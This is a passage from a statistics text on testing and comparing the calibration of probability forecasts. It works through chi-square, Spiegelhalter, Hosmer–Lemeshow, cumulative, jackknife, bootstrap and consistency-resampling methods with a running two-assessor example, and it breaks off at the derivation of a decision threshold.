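| 50% | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 21 | 18 | 1.43 | 1.2 | 1.01 |
| 90% | 18 | 15 | 5.00 | 2.4 | 1.15 |
| Total | 74 | 74 | 9.13 | 7.6 | 8.11 |

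The chi-square is 9.1 on 5 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.10. Spiegelhalter's $z$ is $7.6/\sqrt{8.11} = 2.67$, with a p-value of about 0.008. At the usual 5% level, Spiegelhalter's test clearly rejects perfect calibration, but the chi-square test doesn't.

The two tests give different results because the chi-square test is sensitive to any departure from the forecasts, while Spiegelhalter's test is sensitive mainly to forecasts that are too extreme or too close to 50%. The factor $1-2f$ is positive for forecasts below 50% and negative for those above it, so $z$ rises when too many events occur among the low forecasts or too few among the high ones, and A's forecasts show both patterns. Forecasts that are too close to 50% make $z$ negative. The chi-square test squares the gaps, which removes their direction, and it requires a larger total to reject because chance alone produces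 a larger total with five categories.

Spiegelhalter's test can miss forecasts that are too high overall. Suppose A's 10% and 30% forecasts had been too high by as much as they were actually too low, with 4 events among the 80 cases at 10% and 10 among the 40 at 30%. The chi-square would still be 9.1, but Spiegelhalter's $z$ would fall to −0.14. A's forecasts would now be too high overall instead of too extreme, and the simple $z$ for the average forecast would detect the error ($z = -2.15$, p = 0.03).

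An analyst should therefore choose the test before seeing the outcomes, based on which fault seems most likely. Someone who runs several tests and reports the smallest p-value will reject too many calibrated assessors. Valentin (2026) calculates in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* that ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Correcting for five tests would raise A's p-value from 0.008 to 0.04, which is still below 0.05.

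The p-value of 0.10 is also approximate. More than half of the chi-square statistic comes from the 90% forecasts, where only two non-events are expected, and the chi-square approximation is unreliable for such small counts. The next section describes how to avoid the approximation by simulating outcomes from the forecasts.

### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

When nearly every case has its own forecast, the analyst has to form groups before using the chi-square test. David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow proposed the standard version in 1980. With $e_j$ for the sum of the forecasts in group $j$, their statistic is

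$$\hat C = \sum_j \left[\frac{(O_j - e_j)^2}{e_j} + \frac{\left((N_j - O_j) - (N_j - e_j)\right)^2}{N_j - e_j}\right].$$

The first part compares events and the second compares non-events. If all the forecasts within each group are equal, the statistic is the same as the chi-square above, so A's 9.1 is also a Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic with five groups. Analysts usually use ten groups of equal size.

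The degrees of freedom depend on whether the forecasts come from a model fitted to the same cases. For $g$ groups, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give $g$ degrees of freedom for new cases and $g-2$ for the cases used to fit the model. Fitting pulls the forecasts toward the outcomes, so a smaller statistic is enough to suggest miscalibration. Using the wrong rule can reverse the test's conclusion. With 3 degrees of freedom instead of 5, A's p-value would be 0.03 instead of 0.10.

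The $g-2$ rule came from simulations, according to *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026), and it can fail for large models. *A Generalized Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test for a Family of Generalized Linear Models* (2020) simulated a generalised version of the test with correct models and 100 cases. The rejection rate should have been 5%, but it fell to 0.1% as the number of parameters rose from 1 to 50. With a rejection rate this low, the test will probably also miss many wrong models under these conditions.

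A more familiar problem is that the result depends on the grouping. Merging A's three middle categories gives a p-value of 0.06, and using two groups (10–30% and 50–90%) gives 0.12. Henzi and colleagues found much larger differences between p-values when testing forecasts of credit card default in Taiwan. They recalibrated a logistic model's forecasts by isotonic regression and tested them on 6,000 new cardholders, using five grouping methods and 5 to 20 groups. The 80 p-values ranged from essentially 0 to 0.91. With equal-width groups alone, the p-value was below 0.01 for seven groups and 0.77 for eleven.

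Henzi and colleagues propose a test that works like a series of bets against the assessor. Suppose a sceptic thinks the event happens in 80% of the cases assigned a probability of 90%. Each event multiplies the sceptic's money by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89, and each non-event multiplies it by 0.2/0.1 = 2. If 90% is correct, the average factor is 1, so the sceptic cannot expect to profit. The final multiple is called an *e-value*, and a value of 20 or more rejects calibration at the 5% level. A's twenty 90% forecasts, with 15 events and 5 non-events, would give $(0.8/0.9)^{15} \times 2^5 \approx 5.5$.

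This calculation is valid only if the sceptic chose 80% before seeing the outcomes. Henzi and colleagues choose the bets by fitting an isotonic curve to half of the cases and betting on the other half, then average over many random splits. The e-value was about $10^{29}$ for the original credit card model and 20.04 after isotonic recalibration, just enough to reject perfect calibration. Splitting the data reduces power, and the method is weaker than the ordinary test in samples of fewer than about 2,000 cases.

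### Testing the intercept and slope together

The logistic calibration curve gives another test that needs no groups, of whether the intercept $a$ is 0 and the slope $b$ is 1. The *likelihood-ratio test* compares how probable the outcomes are under the fitted curve, with values $c_i$, and under the original forecasts:

$$G = 2\sum_i \left[Y_i \log\frac{c_i}{f_i} + (1-Y_i)\log\frac{1-c_i}{1-f_i}\right].$$

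Under the null hypothesis, $G$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, one for each coefficient. For A, $G$ is 6.9 and the p-value is 0.03.

All of A's statistic of 6.9 comes from the slope, because the best intercept is 0 when the slope is fixed at 1. An analyst who had planned to test only the slope would compare 6.9 with a chi-square distribution on 1 degree of freedom and get a p-value of 0.009, close to that of Spiegelhalter's test. The joint test is somewhat less sensitive to errors in the slope, but it can also detect forecasts that are too high or too low overall.

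*Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (Sadatsafavi and Petkau, 2023) used the joint test as the gold standard in simulations where the miscalibration followed a straight line on the log-odds scale. No other test had more power in those simulations, but the joint test could perform poorly when the miscalibration was curved. The assessor in the opening section whose 40% and 60% forecasts were each wrong by ten points is an extreme case of this. With 200 cases at each of the four forecast values and the same frequencies, the joint test would detect almost no miscalibration, but the grouped chi-square would be 18.9 on 4 degrees of freedom (p = 0.0008).

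### Adding up the errors in order

Cumulative tests can detect curved miscalibration without grouping the forecasts. The analyst sorts the cases from the lowest forecast to the highest and keeps a running total of the errors $Y-f$. If the forecasts are calibrated, the total wanders randomly around zero. If they are consistently too low over some range, the total climbs there.

In *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, Tygert (2020) recommended plotting this total, divided by the number of cases, against the share of cases included so far. The slope over any range is the average miscalibration there. A's total rises by 4 over the eighty 10% forecasts, a slope of 5 percentage points, and falls by 3 over the twenty 90% forecasts, a slope of −15 percentage points. Tygert warned that random walks often seem to drift for short stretches, so only long, steep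 slopes are good evidence of miscalibration.

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, turned the plot into tests. One uses the range of the total, its maximum minus its minimum. Another uses its largest distance from zero:

$$S = \frac{\max_k \left|\sum_{i=1}^{k}(Y_i-f_i)\right|}{\sqrt{\sum_i f_i(1-f_i)}}.$$

In a large record from a calibrated assessor, $S$ behaves like the greatest distance from zero that *Brownian motion*, a continuous random walk, reaches in one unit of time. $S$ then averages about 1.25 and exceeds 2.24 only 5% of the time. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that these tests can't be manipulated because they have no settings to adjust. This is true when all the forecasts differ, but when some are tied, the analyst has to choose an order for them, and that choice can change the result.

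Sadatsafavi and Petkau split the test in two. One part uses the final total, which measures calibration in the large. The other subtracts the straight line joining the start and end of the path and uses the largest remaining distance. The two parts are independent in large samples, so their p-values can be combined. In the simulations, this "bridge" test usually had more power than the test based on $S$, except when the forecasts were wrong only in their overall level.

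They also applied both tests to models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 23,034 American patients from the GUSTO-I trial. A model fitted to 17,796 patients from other countries passed both tests, with p-values of 0.39 and 0.27. A model fitted to only 500 of those patients failed both, with p-values of 0.01 and below 0.001. Its running total peaked at a forecast of 23%. On average, it overestimated risk by 8.6 percentage points above that forecast and underestimated risk by 0.4 points below it.

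These tests are poorly suited to A's record because the theory assumes a path that can peak anywhere, while A's five values allow the path to be checked at only five points. The running total after each of the five categories is 4, 6, 6, 3 and 0, so $S = 6/\sqrt{31.2} = 1.07$. The corresponding p-value of 0.56 is too high because there are so few points. For the second part of the bridge test, the standard formula gives a p-value of 0.20, but a calculation that allows for the five points puts it between 0.03 and 0.06.

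All the tests so far assume independent cases, which is doubtful for daily weather. *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2020) shows that the test based on $S$ still works if each forecast is for the next time step and is correct given all earlier forecasts and outcomes. Rainy days may cluster, but if a forecaster has used yesterday's weather properly, the forecast errors can't be predicted from it. Forecasts several steps ahead are harder to test because the forecaster hasn't yet seen the outcomes in between, and the errors of overlapping forecasts can be correlated.

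### What a p-value cannot tell

A p-value depends on both the size of the errors and the number of cases, so it doesn't measure the size of the miscalibration. If A's record were twice as long, with the same frequencies, the chi-square would double to 18.3 and its p-value would fall from 0.10 to 0.003. The p-value is also not the probability that the assessor is calibrated.

A poorly calibrated assessor can therefore pass the test when the record is small. Suppose an assessor gives a probability of 80% in each of 20 cases where the true probability is 60%. An exact two-sided test at the 5% level rejects 80% if the event happens in 11 or fewer cases, or in all 20. The chance of this is only about 40%, so the assessor passes about 60% of the time despite an error of 20 percentage points.

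Medical papers sometimes treat a non-significant test result as evidence of good calibration. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a study of patients with cirrhosis and internal bleeding, states that a Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value above 0.05 "indicates acceptance of the null hypothesis" of good calibration. Such a result means only that the test found no clear evidence against calibration, and a test with little power would often give the same result for a badly calibrated model.

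Even a small sample can reveal poor calibration if the errors are large enough. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* applied Spiegelhalter's test to forecasts of whether repeated experiments would again give significant results. With 21 social science studies, four forecasting methods had $z$ values between 3.4 and 7.2. With 18 studies in experimental economics, three of the five methods passed, including one whose Brier score was slightly worse than that from always forecasting the base rate.

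With a very large record, a test can reject perfect calibration even when the error is too small to matter much. Suppose an assessor gives 10% to a million cases and the event happens in 10.2% of them. The standard error is 0.03 percentage points, so the gap of 0.2 points is 6.7 standard errors and the p-value is below one in ten billion. Yet an error that small would change few decisions. Lane notes that a large enough sample will always lead to rejection, because real data never match a theoretical distribution perfectly.

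Researchers can dismiss a Hosmer–Lemeshow result they don't like by citing the test's sensitivity to sample size. *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification* reports p-values of 0.11 in the data used to fit its model of kidney injury in patients with sepsis and 0.002 in the validation data. The paper attributes the second result partly to this sensitivity and considers the model adequately calibrated, citing its calibration curve. The explanation may be correct, but there is little point in running the test if only a pass counts as evidence.

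Significance tests are more informative when perfect calibration is a realistic possibility. Sadatsafavi and Petkau give two examples: a model tested on another sample from the population used to develop it, and a model that someone has just recalibrated. They still advise against judging calibration by whether a p-value falls below an arbitrary cut-off.

### Testing whether the error is tolerable

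Alternatively, the analyst can decide in advance how large an error is acceptable, then test whether the true error is smaller. The null hypothesis is that the error is too large, so rejecting it is evidence of adequate calibration. For a single forecast value, the analyst can calculate a 90% confidence interval for the event frequency and check whether all of it lies within the acceptable range around the forecast. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the range.

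The table applies this to forecasts of 10% with a tolerance of 2 points, so the true frequency has to be between 8% and 12%. The first row is A's record, and the others are invented.

| Cases given 10% | Observed frequency | p-value for exactly 10% | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15% | 0.14 | 8.4% to 21.6% | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 10.2% | 0.83 | 8.6% to 11.8% | Tolerable |
| 1,000,000 | 10.2% | Below 0.0000001 | 10.15% to 10.25% | Tolerable |
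| 20,000 | 14% | Below 0.0000001 | 13.6% to 14.4% | Too large |

The first two rows pass the ordinary test and the last two fail it. The tolerance test also distinguishes the record that is too short to judge from the one that shows adequate calibration, and the trivial error from the serious one. It needs more data, however. Even if the event occurred in exactly 10% of cases, the interval would fit within the tolerance only with more than about 600 cases.

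To test the whole curve, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, calculate a band that contains the entire true calibration curve with at least 95% confidence. They assume only that the event frequency never falls as the forecast rises, so the average frequency in any block of neighbouring cases lies between the frequencies at the block's lowest and highest forecasts. Exact binomial limits on that average therefore also limit the curve, from above at the lowest forecast and from below at the highest. They combine the limits from many blocks, correcting for the number of blocks, to get the band. If the band stays within the tolerance everywhere, the analyst can conclude that the forecasts are well enough calibrated.

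They tested three models of low birth weight on a million American births. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected all three, with p-values of essentially zero. The band for the first model contained the diagonal everywhere and was narrow at low forecasts, where a forecast of 5% corresponded to a true probability between 4.6% and 6.7%. The bands for the other two excluded the diagonal in places, which showed where the forecasts were wrong. The third model, for example, was miscalibrated below 10%, probably the most important range for medical decisions. The bands are too wide to be useful with fewer than about 5,000 cases, so they would not help with A's record.

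The analyst also has to choose whether the assessor passes or fails when the data are inconclusive. In the tolerance test above, the assessor fails unless the data show that the error is small. Valentin's checks can also include a tolerance, but they pass a forecasting system unless the data show a problem, so a short record makes passing easier. They can also be set to reject only overconfidence, which is useful when underconfidence does little harm. For example, a robot near a cliff that overestimates the uncertainty about its position will only keep further from the edge.

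## Comparing two assessors with the jackknife and the bootstrap

Suppose a second assessor, B, gave probabilities for the same 200 cases as Assessor A but used only two values. B gave 25% to 120 cases, 30 of which were events, and 55% to the other 80, 44 of which were events. The table shows how the two sets of forecasts overlap, with the number of events in brackets.

| A's forecast | B gave 25% | B gave 55% | All |
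|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 (12) | 0 | 80 (12) |
| 30% | 20 (7) | 20 (7) | 40 (14) |
| 50% | 10 (5) | 20 (10) | 30 (15) |
| 70% | 10 (6) | 20 (12) | 30 (18) |
| 90% | 0 | 20 (15) | 20 (15) |
| All | 120 (30) | 80 (44) | 200 (74) |

B's event frequencies are exactly 25% and 55%, so B's reliability-in-the-small is 0, while A's is 0.00525, and B looks better calibrated. But another 200 cases would give both assessors different scores, and B's would almost certainly rise, since it cannot go below 0. We need the *standard error* of the difference before concluding anything from it. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary from one record to another.

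The comparison is more precise if both assessors forecast the same cases, and it is fairer because neither can benefit from an easier set. *Computerized prediction of intensive care unit discharge after cardiac surgery*, for example, compared a statistical model with EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, on 499 patients. Nurses' predictions covered only 396 of them, so comparing the model fairly with the nurses requires scoring it on those 396.

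The gain in precision comes from shared luck. If an event happens after both assessors gave it a low probability, both scores suffer, and much of the effect disappears when we subtract one from the other. In general,

$$\text{SE}(A-B) = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)},$$

and the covariance is usually positive when the cases are the same. The Brier score shows how much this can matter. A's Brier score is 0.194 and B's is 0.2115, so A does better by 0.0175 despite the worse calibration. The standard error of that difference is 0.013. With two separate records of 200 cases it would be 0.021, and matching the precision of the paired comparison would take about two and a half times as many cases.

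### The jackknife step by step

The jackknife estimates a statistic's bias and standard error by recomputing it with each case left out in turn. According to *Statistical Inference* (2016), Maurice Quenouille proposed it in 1949 to estimate bias. John Tukey later extended it to variances and named it after the pocket knife, a rough tool that can handle many jobs.

Let $T$ be the statistic computed from all $n$ cases. The steps are:

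1. Leave out case $i$ and recompute the statistic from the other $n-1$ cases. Call the result $T_{(-i)}$.
2. Repeat this for every case and let $\bar T$ be the average of the $n$ results.
3. Estimate the bias as $(n-1)(\bar T - T)$ and subtract it from $T$.
4. Calculate a *pseudo-value* for each case, $P_i = nT - (n-1)T_{(-i)}$.
5. Estimate the standard error as the standard deviation of the pseudo-values divided by $\sqrt n$.

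The third step works because many biases are roughly inversely proportional to the number of cases. If the bias is $c/n$ with all the cases, it is $c/(n-1)$ with one case missing. The difference is $c/\left(n(n-1)\right)$, and multiplying it by $n-1$ gives back $c/n$. The corrected value can also be written as $nT-(n-1)\bar T$, and *Bias Correction with Jackknife, Bootstrap, and Taylor Series* (2017) derives these two weights from the requirement that the $1/n$ terms cancel. The remaining bias is usually much smaller, of order $1/n^2$.

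The pseudo-value measures how much one case contributes to the statistic. For a simple average, it is just that case's own value. The average of the pseudo-values is the corrected statistic, and step 5 treats them as if they were $n$ independent observations. The corresponding variance formula is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (P_i-\bar P)^2 = \frac{n-1}{n}\sum_i \left(T_{(-i)}-\bar T\right)^2.$$

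A's record has 200 leave-one-out values, but only nine are distinct, because events within a category are interchangeable, and so are non-events. In the 50% category, events and non-events also give the same value. For example, leaving out one of the five non-events at 90% leaves 15 events in 19 cases, a frequency of 78.9%. The squared gap in that category, multiplied by the number of cases, falls from 0.45 to 0.232. This lowers the total over all categories from 1.05 to 0.832, and dividing by the 199 remaining cases gives 0.00418.

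| Case left out | Number of such cases | Score without it | Pseudo-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, event | 12 | 0.00488 | 0.078 |
| 10%, non-event | 68 | 0.00534 | −0.013 |
| 30%, event | 14 | 0.00499 | 0.057 |
| 30%, non-event | 26 | 0.00546 | −0.036 |
| 50%, either | 30 | 0.00532 | −0.009 |
| 70%, event | 18 | 0.00566 | −0.076 |
| 70%, non-event | 12 | 0.00469 | 0.118 |
| 90%, event | 15 | 0.00556 | −0.056 |
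| 90%, non-event | 5 | 0.00418 | 0.218 |

The average of the 200 scores is 0.0052768. The estimated bias is 199 × (0.0052768 − 0.00525) = 0.0053, and the corrected score is −0.0001, or practically zero. The pseudo-values have a standard deviation of 0.060, so the standard error is 0.060/√200 = 0.0042.

This is the same corrected score that the Ferro and Fricker formula gave. The two methods agree exactly for any record with fixed categories of at least two cases each, because the jackknife bias estimate simplifies algebraically to their formula. The jackknife is still useful because it also gives a standard error and works for many statistics that have no such formula.

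The pseudo-values also show which cases contribute most to the variance. The five non-events at 90% are 2.5% of the cases but account for a third of it. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens* includes this kind of jackknife check alongside its calibration curve, to see whether individual specimens had too much influence on a diagnostic model for drug-resistant infections.

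A common mistake is to use the standard deviation of the leave-one-out values as the standard error. These values barely differ, because any two of them come from samples that differ in only one case. In A's record, their standard deviation is 0.0003, and the correct formula multiplies this by about 14 to get the standard error. *Evaluating discrimination of prediction models for recurrent clinical events* applied the jackknife to an epilepsy model's discrimination. When single patients were left out, the intervals shrank to single points. Leaving out groups of patients gave an interval of 0.537 to 0.771 for the model's concordance statistic of 0.654. That estimate could hardly be exact, and omitting the multiplication would explain the single-point intervals.

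*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) shows how large the bias correction can be. The paper studied why machine-learning models were less accurate on a replicated data set than on the original. After an adjustment for how the examples were selected, the jackknife reduced the estimated accuracy gap from 5.7% to 4.6%. The paper reports both jackknife intervals and intervals from 400 bootstrap samples.

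For the Brier score, the choice between the two methods hardly matters. *Application of Resampling Techniques to the Statistical Analysis of the Brier Score* (2001) used both, including for two scores from the same patients, and found almost no difference. The Brier score is a simple average, so it has no bias to remove, and *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulations and their Statistical Analysis* notes that the jackknife reproduces the usual error bars for simple averages. The choice can matter more for reliability-in-the-small, which is not a simple average.

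### The paired comparison

To compare A and B, we leave out the same case from both records, recompute both scores, and take the difference. The pseudo-values for the difference in scores are $P_i^A - P_i^B$, and their standard deviation allows for the shared cases.

| | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.00525 | 0 | 0.00525 |
| Estimated bias | 0.0053 | 0.0022 | 0.0031 |
| Corrected score | −0.0001 | −0.0022 | 0.0021 |
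| Jackknife standard error | 0.0042 | 0.0001 | 0.0043 |

About 60% of the raw difference is bias. The remaining 0.0021 is half a standard error, so the scores give no real evidence that B is better calibrated than A.

The bias favours B because B used fewer categories. Each category adds a chance difference to the raw score, so if both assessors were perfectly calibrated, A would average 0.00425 and B 0.0022. An assessor who gave 37% to every case would do better still, at about 0.0012. Assessors could therefore improve their raw scores by rounding their forecasts to a few values, without becoming better calibrated. Comparing corrected scores removes this advantage on average.

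Comparing the calibration slopes is a more sensitive test here. A's slope is 0.67, with a standard error of 0.12. B's logistic curve passes exactly through both observed frequencies, so B's slope is 1, with a standard error of 0.24. The difference of 0.33 is 1.7 times its paired standard error of about 0.20 (p ≈ 0.09). If the same slopes came from two separate records, the standard error would be 0.27 and the p-value about 0.21.

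The slopes detect more because reliability-in-the-small squares each gap, which discards its direction. A's four non-zero gaps all indicate forecasts that are too extreme, and the slope combines them as evidence of a single fault. Reliability-in-the-small treats them as four unrelated gaps, each of which could be due to chance. The slopes would lose this advantage if A's errors followed a curve that left the slope near 1.

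We can't conclude that A's slope is clearly below B's just because A's is clearly below 1 and B's is not. B's 95% interval, about 0.54 to 1.46, includes A's estimate. B's two forecast values are close together, so the record provides little evidence about whether B's forecasts are too extreme.

### Where the jackknife fails

B's jackknife standard error of 0.0001 is far too small. If B is perfectly calibrated, the raw score has a standard deviation of about 0.0022 across records of 200 cases, nearly twenty times as large.

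The cause is the shape of the squared gap. If a category has a gap $g$ and a small change in the data moves it by $h$, the squared gap changes by

$$(g+h)^2 - g^2 = 2gh + h^2.$$

The jackknife measures the effect of removing one case, which is so small that $h^2$ is negligible and $2gh$ accounts for nearly all of it. When $g$ is zero, $2gh$ is also zero, so the score seems to barely depend on the data. But the differences between one record and another are much larger, and for those $h^2$ matters a lot. The same problem affects A to a lesser degree. If A's observed frequencies were the true ones, the standard deviation of the score would be about 0.006 instead of 0.0042.

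Near perfect calibration, the score is also far from normally distributed. It cannot fall below zero and has a long upper tail, so the usual interval of two standard errors on either side makes little sense. For A, the interval around the corrected score would run from about −0.008 to 0.008, but the true miscalibration cannot lie in the negative half.

Such intervals appear in print. In *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?*, Töredi, Mansour and colleagues (2026) measured how well White participants' confidence matched their accuracy in picking a culprit from a lineup. Their calibration index, which is 0 for perfect calibration and cannot be lower, was 0.03 for White culprits (interval −0.009 to 0.07) and 0.01 for Asian culprits (−0.005 to 0.04). Both intervals extend below 0. The indices did not differ significantly, although a comparison of accuracy at each confidence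 level found differences at three of the four levels. Töredi and colleagues attribute such disagreements partly to the two measures using the lineup decisions differently, but an overall squared index would also be less sensitive than a comparison at each level.

The jackknife also fails for statistics that are not smooth, which can jump or abruptly change direction when the data change slightly. The ECE has a kink wherever a gap is zero, because it uses the gap's absolute value. A's 50% forecasts have a gap of exactly zero, so leaving out any one of those 30 cases makes the gap larger. The jackknife then estimates the bias of A's ECE at 7.5 percentage points, which is more than the ECE itself (6 points). If one of the 15 events at 50% had been a non-event, the estimated bias would have been zero. Neither estimate is believable, because a perfectly calibrated assessor with A's categories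 would have an ECE of about 4.8 points by chance.

The largest gap, $E_{\max}$, has a similar problem. It depends only on A's 90% forecasts, so leaving out any of the other 180 cases does not change it. The jackknife estimate of its bias is exactly zero, even though a perfectly calibrated assessor with these categories would have a largest gap of more than 10 points on average. The jackknife is also poorly suited to medians such as E50, and to scores based on equal-count groups, whose boundaries move when a case is removed.

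### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap makes larger changes to the data. To compare two assessors:

1. Draw 200 cases at random from the record, putting each one back before the next draw. Each case keeps A's forecast, B's forecast and the outcome together.
2. Compute both assessors' statistics on the new sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Use the standard deviation of the differences as the standard error, or take the middle 95% of them as an interval.

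Some cases will appear two or three times in a sample and others not at all. Drawing separate samples for A and B would lose the benefit of the shared cases.

With many repetitions, B's score has a standard deviation of 0.0022, which is the correct value for a calibrated assessor. The jackknife did not give this value. The standard deviation of the difference between A and B is about 0.006, so the corrected difference of 0.0021 is only about a third of a standard error.

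The interval in step 4 needs care with calibration scores, because resampling adds the upward bias a second time. A's resampled scores average about 0.010, twice A's actual score. B's are never below zero and average 0.0022, so the middle 95% of them can lie entirely above B's actual score of 0. The average resampled score minus the original score estimates the bias. This gives 0.0052 for A and 0.0022 for B, almost the same as the jackknife estimates. Slopes have little bias, so their bootstrap intervals are easier to trust.

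Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, used 10,000 bootstrap samples to compare two ways of examining fingerprints. Participants either compared a crime-scene print with a suspect's print alone, or chose among the suspect's print and three "fillers" known not to match. Those who picked a filler learned of the mistake at once, which was supposed to reduce overconfidence. The study measured calibration with what psychologists call the calibration statistic, which is the same quantity as reliability-in-the-small (see the formula in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*).

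| Judgements that the prints matched | Fillers | Suspect's print alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 undergraduates | 0.12 | 0.02 | Below 0.001 |
| 105 forensic science students | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.042 |

Among the undergraduates, a typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 35 percentage points with fillers and 14 without (the square roots of 0.12 and 0.02), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Rath and colleagues suggest that the fillers made the task harder, and people tend to be more overconfident on harder tasks.

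**Resampling by cluster.** Each participant in that study made eight judgements, and some people are more overconfident than others, so the judgements are not independent. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole participants, keeping each person's judgements together. If each participant contributed five match judgements with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the variance multiplier from the section on clustered cases would be 1.4, and a p-value of 0.042 that ignored clustering would rise to about 0.09. The result for the undergraduates would still be significant after a correction of that size.

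The jackknife can also leave out one cluster at a time instead of one case. Neither method works well with only a few clusters, because it is hard to estimate how much hospitals vary from a handful of them.

A record can have more than one kind of cluster. In *Reliability of Trachoma Clinical Grading*, 18 trainees graded the same 200 photographs for signs of trachoma, an eye infection. The study calculated a reliability error for each trainee and resampled the trainees 999 times to get bootstrap intervals for agreement with the experts. These intervals show how much the agreement might change if different trainees graded the same photographs. To find out how much one trainee's score depends on the choice of photographs, an analyst would resample the photographs instead.

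### Consistency resampling

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if the observed frequencies were the true ones, whereas *consistency resampling* assumes that the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. It keeps the forecasts but replaces the outcomes with simulated ones, using each forecast as the probability of the event. In a case with a forecast of 30%, for example, the simulated event occurs with probability 30%. Repeating this many times shows how large the gaps between forecasts and event frequencies can be by chance alone.

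*Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) used resampling of this kind to add "consistency bars" to reliability diagrams. Each bar shows the range in which the observed frequency would probably fall if the forecasts were reliable. When the categories are fixed, as in A's record, the binomial distribution gives the bars without simulation. The table shows the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

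| A's forecast | Cases | Consistency bar | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 5% to 16% | 15% |
| 30% | 40 | 18% to 43% | 35% |
| 50% | 30 | 37% to 63% | 50% |
| 70% | 30 | 57% to 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 80% to 100% | 75% |

The observed frequency for the 90% forecasts falls outside its bar. This is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks, because with five bars, a perfectly calibrated assessor would have at least one frequency outside its bar about 29% of the time.

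Consistency resampling also gives p-values for any calibration statistic. The p-value is the share of simulated records with a result at least as bad as the real one. It is about 0.3 for A's reliability-in-the-small, so that score alone is unremarkable. The p-value for the grouped chi-square stays at about 0.10 when an exact calculation is used for the 90% forecasts, so the usual approximation was good enough despite the small expected count.

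Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, distinguish consistency bands from confidence bands for the isotonic curve. A consistency band lies around the diagonal and shows where the estimated curve would probably fall if the forecasts were calibrated. A confidence band lies around the estimated curve and shows where the true curve probably is. They make a confidence band by simulating outcomes from the isotonic probabilities instead of the original forecasts. In their simulations, 90% bands of both kinds had roughly the right coverage or were slightly too wide.

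Consistency bars and bootstrap confidence intervals can lead to different conclusions. For A's 90% forecasts, the consistency bar runs from 80% to 100% and excludes the observed frequency of 75%. A 90% bootstrap interval around 75% runs from 60% to 90%, so it just includes the forecast. The bootstrap interval is wider because outcomes vary more when the chance of an event is 75% than when it is 90%. The consistency bar is better for judging whether the forecasts could be calibrated, while the confidence interval is more useful for estimating how often events occur when A gives them a 90% chance.

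Simulation becomes slow with very large records. By default, Dimitriadis and colleagues' software resamples to produce consistency bands for records of up to 1,000 cases and for some larger ones with many distinct forecasts. Otherwise it uses large-sample formulas. Both approaches assume that the cases are independent, or at least that their order carries no information, so the bands will usually be too narrow for clustered cases. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, extend the bands to forecasts of quantities. They used them to check two models of butterfly population size and found both reliable, although one discriminated much better.

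Lane describes a broader version of consistency resampling. It draws the forecasts with replacement and then simulates each outcome from an estimated calibration curve. This method can work with smaller data sets than the ordinary bootstrap can, but the results depend on how well the curve fits. When the curve is the diagonal, the method becomes the test of perfect calibration.

Consistency resampling is harder to use for comparing two assessors, because they give different probabilities to the same case. If we simulated outcomes from A's forecasts, an average of 26 events would occur among the 120 cases to which B gave 25%, but B needs 30 to be calibrated. To simulate outcomes for which both assessors are calibrated, we would have to choose an event probability for every combination of their forecasts, and many choices would fit. Lane reports that significance tests comparing two models'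 calibration are much less common than tests of a single model, because a suitable null distribution is difficult to calculate. The paired bootstrap avoids this difficulty by resampling the observed outcomes.

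## Calibration, discrimination and decisions made at a threshold

Assessor A has the better Brier score and Assessor B has the better calibration in this record, but neither result is enough to determine whose forecasts a doctor should use. If she acts whenever the forecast reaches a certain threshold, all that matters is which cases reach it. A large error that moves no case across the threshold doesn't affect her decisions, while a small error close to the threshold can lead to worse decisions than she would make without the forecasts.

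### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to operate on a patient who has a probability $p$ of cancer. There are four possible outcomes, each with a cost: $C_{TP}$ if she operates and there is cancer, $C_{FP}$ if she operates and there is none, $C_{FN}$ if she leaves a cancer alone, and $C_{TN}$ if she leaves a healthy patient alone. Operating has the lower expected cost if

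$$p\,(C_{FN}-C_{TP}) > (1-p)\,(C_{FP}-C_{TN}).$$

The first bracket is the gain $G$ from operating on someone who needs it, and the second is the harm $H$ of operating on someone who doesn't. At the decision threshold $t$ the two sides are equal, so

$$\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{H}{G}, \qquad t=\frac{H}{H+G}.$$

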